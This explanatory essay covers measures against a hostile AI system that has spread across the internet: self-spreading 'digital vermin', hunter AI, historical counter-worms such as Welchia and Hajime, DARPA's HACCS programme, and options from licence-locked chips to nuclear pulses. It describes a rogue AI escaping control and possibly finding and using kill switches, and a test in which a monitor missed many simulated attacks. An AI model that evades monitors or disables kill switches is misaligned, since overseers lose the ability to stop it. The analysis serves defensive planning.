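Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or a shutdown, although nobody has built it. One version, which he calls "digital vermin" and credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and keep their processors busy with useless calculations. The hostile system would then have too little computing power to plan attacks.

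The epidemic model gives an idea of how much computing power the vermin would need to take. In the example with ten-day cleaning, protecting 57 per cent of the machines stopped the outbreak from growing. Taking 57 per cent of the computing power from every copy of the worm would have the same effect, if how fast the worm spreads depends only on that power. But the vermin would also slow down the owner's programs, including those in a hospital or a power station. The hostile system could also delete the vermin, so they would have to keep changing to survive.

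Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch, but treats it as optional because the hostile AI might find the switch and use it. Leaving it out might make sense if the alternative were extinction. In any lesser emergency, leaving it out would mean releasing a worm that nobody could stop in order to get rid of another one.

Vermeer's other version, which he calls "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the hostile system and remove them. If it worked, it would do less harm, because it would not touch the owner's programs and could leave the machine when it finished. It would also have more computing power, since governments could give it whole data centres while the hostile system had to steal processors one at a time.

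On an infected machine, however, the hunter would have to break in. In the cyber range contests, the defending agents that did well started with administrator passwords and a description of the network. A hunter would have neither on a stranger's computer, and the hostile system might already have patched the vulnerability it used to get in. *White Worms Don't Work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) noted that attackers commonly do this to keep rivals out.

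A hunter also has to remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that this would make it less effective, because a system that needs human approval to act will be slower than one that doesn't. He describes both versions as "tool AI", meaning narrow systems with little or no autonomy. That description is hard to reconcile with a program that has to break into unfamiliar machines and adapt to an intelligent opponent.

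Another AI system could watch the hunter and report misbehaviour, but such monitors have been unreliable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic showed its monitoring system 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The system caught only 8 of the attacks all ten times and never caught 20 of them. Anthropic had designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show how often a monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour. But a hunter would have to be good at hacking, and so at the kind of actions a monitor needs to recognise.

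### Earlier worms that fought worms

The idea of sending one self-moving program to remove another is as old as computer worms. In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American company BBN, wrote Creeper to show that a program could move between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that could copy itself, then wrote Reaper, which visited each computer and shut down any copy of Creeper it found.

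People often describe Creeper as the first malware and Reaper as the first antivirus program. Kopriva (2021), in *50 years of malware?*, points out that Creeper was harmless and that the computers' operators had agreed to the experiment. There were at most 28 of these computers, so Reaper could visit them all. In *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, OSnews asked Ray Tomlinson whether something similar could control modern viruses, and he said he had thought about it for 45 seconds and did not consider it practical.

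In August 2003, a week after a worm called Blaster began infecting Windows computers, a second worm called Welchia began removing it without the owners' agreement. Welchia also installed Microsoft's patch and was programmed to delete itself in 2004, but it opened a back door. Weaver and Ellis argue that its author installed the patch mainly to keep control of the machines and get rid of a competitor that made them unstable.

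Welchia did more damage to networks than Blaster, the worm it removed. Blaster searched for new victims fairly slowly, whereas Welchia sent so many test messages that it congested the networks it was on. According to Weaver and Ellis, Welchia was the worm that disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps network. Even an author with good intentions could have made the same mistake, because the problem was in how the worm looked for machines.

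The Hajime worm appeared in October 2016, and the motives behind it are still unknown. It infected many of the same cameras and routers as Mirai, a botnet that caused major internet outages in the United States later that month. Broadcom's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017) reports that Hajime used the same default passwords as Mirai, plus two more. After infecting a device, Hajime blocked some of the connections that other malware used to get in.

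Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, tracked the worm for more than a year and found that it had never attacked anyone. It grew to about 95,000 active devices after its author added a new way to break in. But a copy typically lasted only about five hours, which suggested that owners often restarted their devices and Hajime then reinfected them. After a restart, Mirai could infect a device before Hajime did.

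According to IBTimes UK's *Hajime*, Symantec researcher Waylon Grange questioned whether anyone should trust Hajime's author, who was still installing a back door. If the author had turned against the owners of the infected devices, defenders would have had trouble responding, because Hajime had no central server to seize. Herwig and colleagues considered several ways to cut off its orders but found none satisfactory. One would have damaged the public file-sharing network that carried the orders, and another would have blocked innocent people who shared an internet address with an infected device.

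### Can a counter-worm catch up?

A counter-worm, a self-spreading program released to remove or block another one, starts late because its makers first have to notice the outbreak. Weaver and Ellis simulated a worm that could infect 300,000 computers. They released an equally fast counter-worm from one machine when the first worm had reached only 30, and in the median run it protected less than 3 per cent of the computers. While targets are plentiful, two equally fast worms grow in proportion, so a counter-worm that starts with one machine against 30 ends up with about one in 31 of the computers, close to the simulation's result.

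An AI worm would leave more time to respond than the fast worms that Weaver and Ellis had in mind. Suppose one has reached 10,000 machines and doubles every three days, while a hunter with better hardware doubles every day. If the hunter starts on one machine, it catches up in about 20 days, when each is on about a million machines. If it starts on 1,000 machines, it catches up in about five days, when the worm has reached about 32,000. The hunter's starting number therefore matters a great deal, which is an argument for having defensive agents in place before an outbreak.

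Weaver and Ellis assumed that the counter-worm could protect clean machines but could not retake infected ones. Even if it caught up, a hunter with the same limit would slow the outbreak without ending it.

### Should defensive agents already be in place?

In August 2026, while writing about the Toronto worm in *Import AI 467*, Clark suggested that people may need to release their own agents as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. He expects the internet to become an ecology of attacking and defending agents. The defending agents would already be widespread when an outbreak began, so the hostile ones would not have a head start.

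The comparison leaves out permission. White blood cells defend the body they belong to, whereas agents released onto the internet would enter machines that belong to other people. eWeek's *Up With Good Worms* defends such intrusions by comparing the owner of an infected computer to someone with a contagious disease, whom the authorities may quarantine. It also argues that a worm that might cause a few more problems would do little further harm to a computer that criminals already control.

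This is a reasonable argument for machines that are certainly infected and do nothing important, but a worm can't always tell which machines those are. In Weaver and Ellis's example, a critical computer has to restart to install a patch, and the restart may do more harm than the infection. Quarantine also depends on a public authority that can be held responsible, but most counter-worms have had anonymous authors.

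Entering someone else's computer without permission is a crime in most countries, whatever the intention, and a government's approval would not make it legal abroad. If the agent caused serious damage in another country, that country's government might treat this as an act of war. A fault in the agent would also be hard to correct. Schneier (2005) argued in *Benevolent Worms* that people cannot shut down a self-spreading program when they discover a problem with it.

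DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems* (HACCS) describes a programme to develop safer agents of this kind. They would enter networks containing a botnet, find the malware and disable it, even if the owners didn't know about the infection. A 2017 presentation of the same name by the programme's manager, Keromytis, lists Welchia and Hajime as examples of an approach that was feasible but "unreliable and unsafe".

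By the end of the programme's four years, contractors were to survey 80 per cent of internet addresses with 95 per cent accuracy and mathematically verify 95 per cent of the agents' code, as well as the rules limiting what the agents could do. If "95 per cent accuracy" means one address in 20 is wrong, the survey would still misjudge about 170 million addresses. The programme did not cover the legal authority to use the agents. DARPA now lists the programme as complete but doesn't report in its summary whether the agents met the targets.

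Weaver and Ellis recommend programs that owners install themselves and that accept updates from a known source. These programs don't need to search for victims or break in, so they can be faster than a worm and stay on the machines where they were installed. Microsoft has used this approach since January 2005, when it began sending Windows computers a monthly tool that removes common malware. The first version removed both Blaster and Welchia.

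A defensive agent installed with permission could do more than such a tool, because it could look for a worm that behaves differently on each machine. It would still be a tempting target, since anyone who took over its update system could reach every machine running it. It also wouldn't help much where the hostile system had already disabled it. The biggest gap is in cheap devices that no longer receive updates, which are also where a counter-worm would be most useful. For those, internet providers could disconnect infected customers, which is slower than a counter-worm but doesn't require breaking into the devices.

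### Choosing between the measures

The table compares measures against an AI system that has already spread worldwide. The entries for competing AI and hunting AI are rough estimates, since neither exists.

| Measure | Reach | Speed | Reversibility | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pulses | About 100,000 km² at high strength per explosion | Immediate for each explosion, with unknown gaps between them | None | Catastrophic, with a risk of nuclear war |
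| Withdrawing internet routes | Nearly everywhere, if all the largest providers take part | Minutes to hours after they agree | High | Severe, and worse the longer it lasts |
| Shutting down the naming system | Worldwide, but easy for AI to avoid | About a day | High | Severe |
| Cutting cables and exchanges | Most long-distance traffic | Days or longer | High if unplugged, low if destroyed | Severe, with a risk of conflict |
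| Competing AI | Any machine it can enter | Days to weeks | Low without a working kill switch | Slow or failing computers |
| Hunting AI | Any machine it can enter | Days to weeks | Uncertain | Small if it works, severe if it goes wrong |
| Agents installed with permission | Maintained machines only | Hours to days | High | Usually small |

Vermeer suggests combining several measures, starting with specialised AI hunters, then an internet shutdown, and a nuclear pulse as the last resort. But these measures would interfere with one another. A shutdown would cut the hunters off from the data centres that gave them their main advantage, and a pulse could destroy the machines they were running on. Disconnecting one region at a time might work better, because hunters or human teams could use computers inside each region to clean it before anyone reconnected it.

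Chips that stop working without a valid licence might one day be a less destructive way to cut off computing power. Axios describes a 2024 proposal for such chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A worm on stolen processors would be covered by their owners' licences, so the authorities would have to refuse renewal for whole data centres, which would also stop the legitimate work done there. They could do that remotely and reverse it later. But the proposal depends on every country that makes advanced chips agreeing to build in the mechanism, and it would not affect older chips or household devices.

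Smith and colleagues report that officials in the RAND crisis exercise also thought existing capabilities were insufficient against widely spread rogue agents. Vermeer concludes that governments should concentrate on prevention and agree on a response before they need one. Advance agreement would help most with an internet shutdown, since network operators could decide which connections to cut first, which services to keep running, and how to reach one another while the network was down. It would help much less with a nuclear pulse, because a government that saw warheads exploding overhead would have only minutes to decide whether to believe what it had been told.
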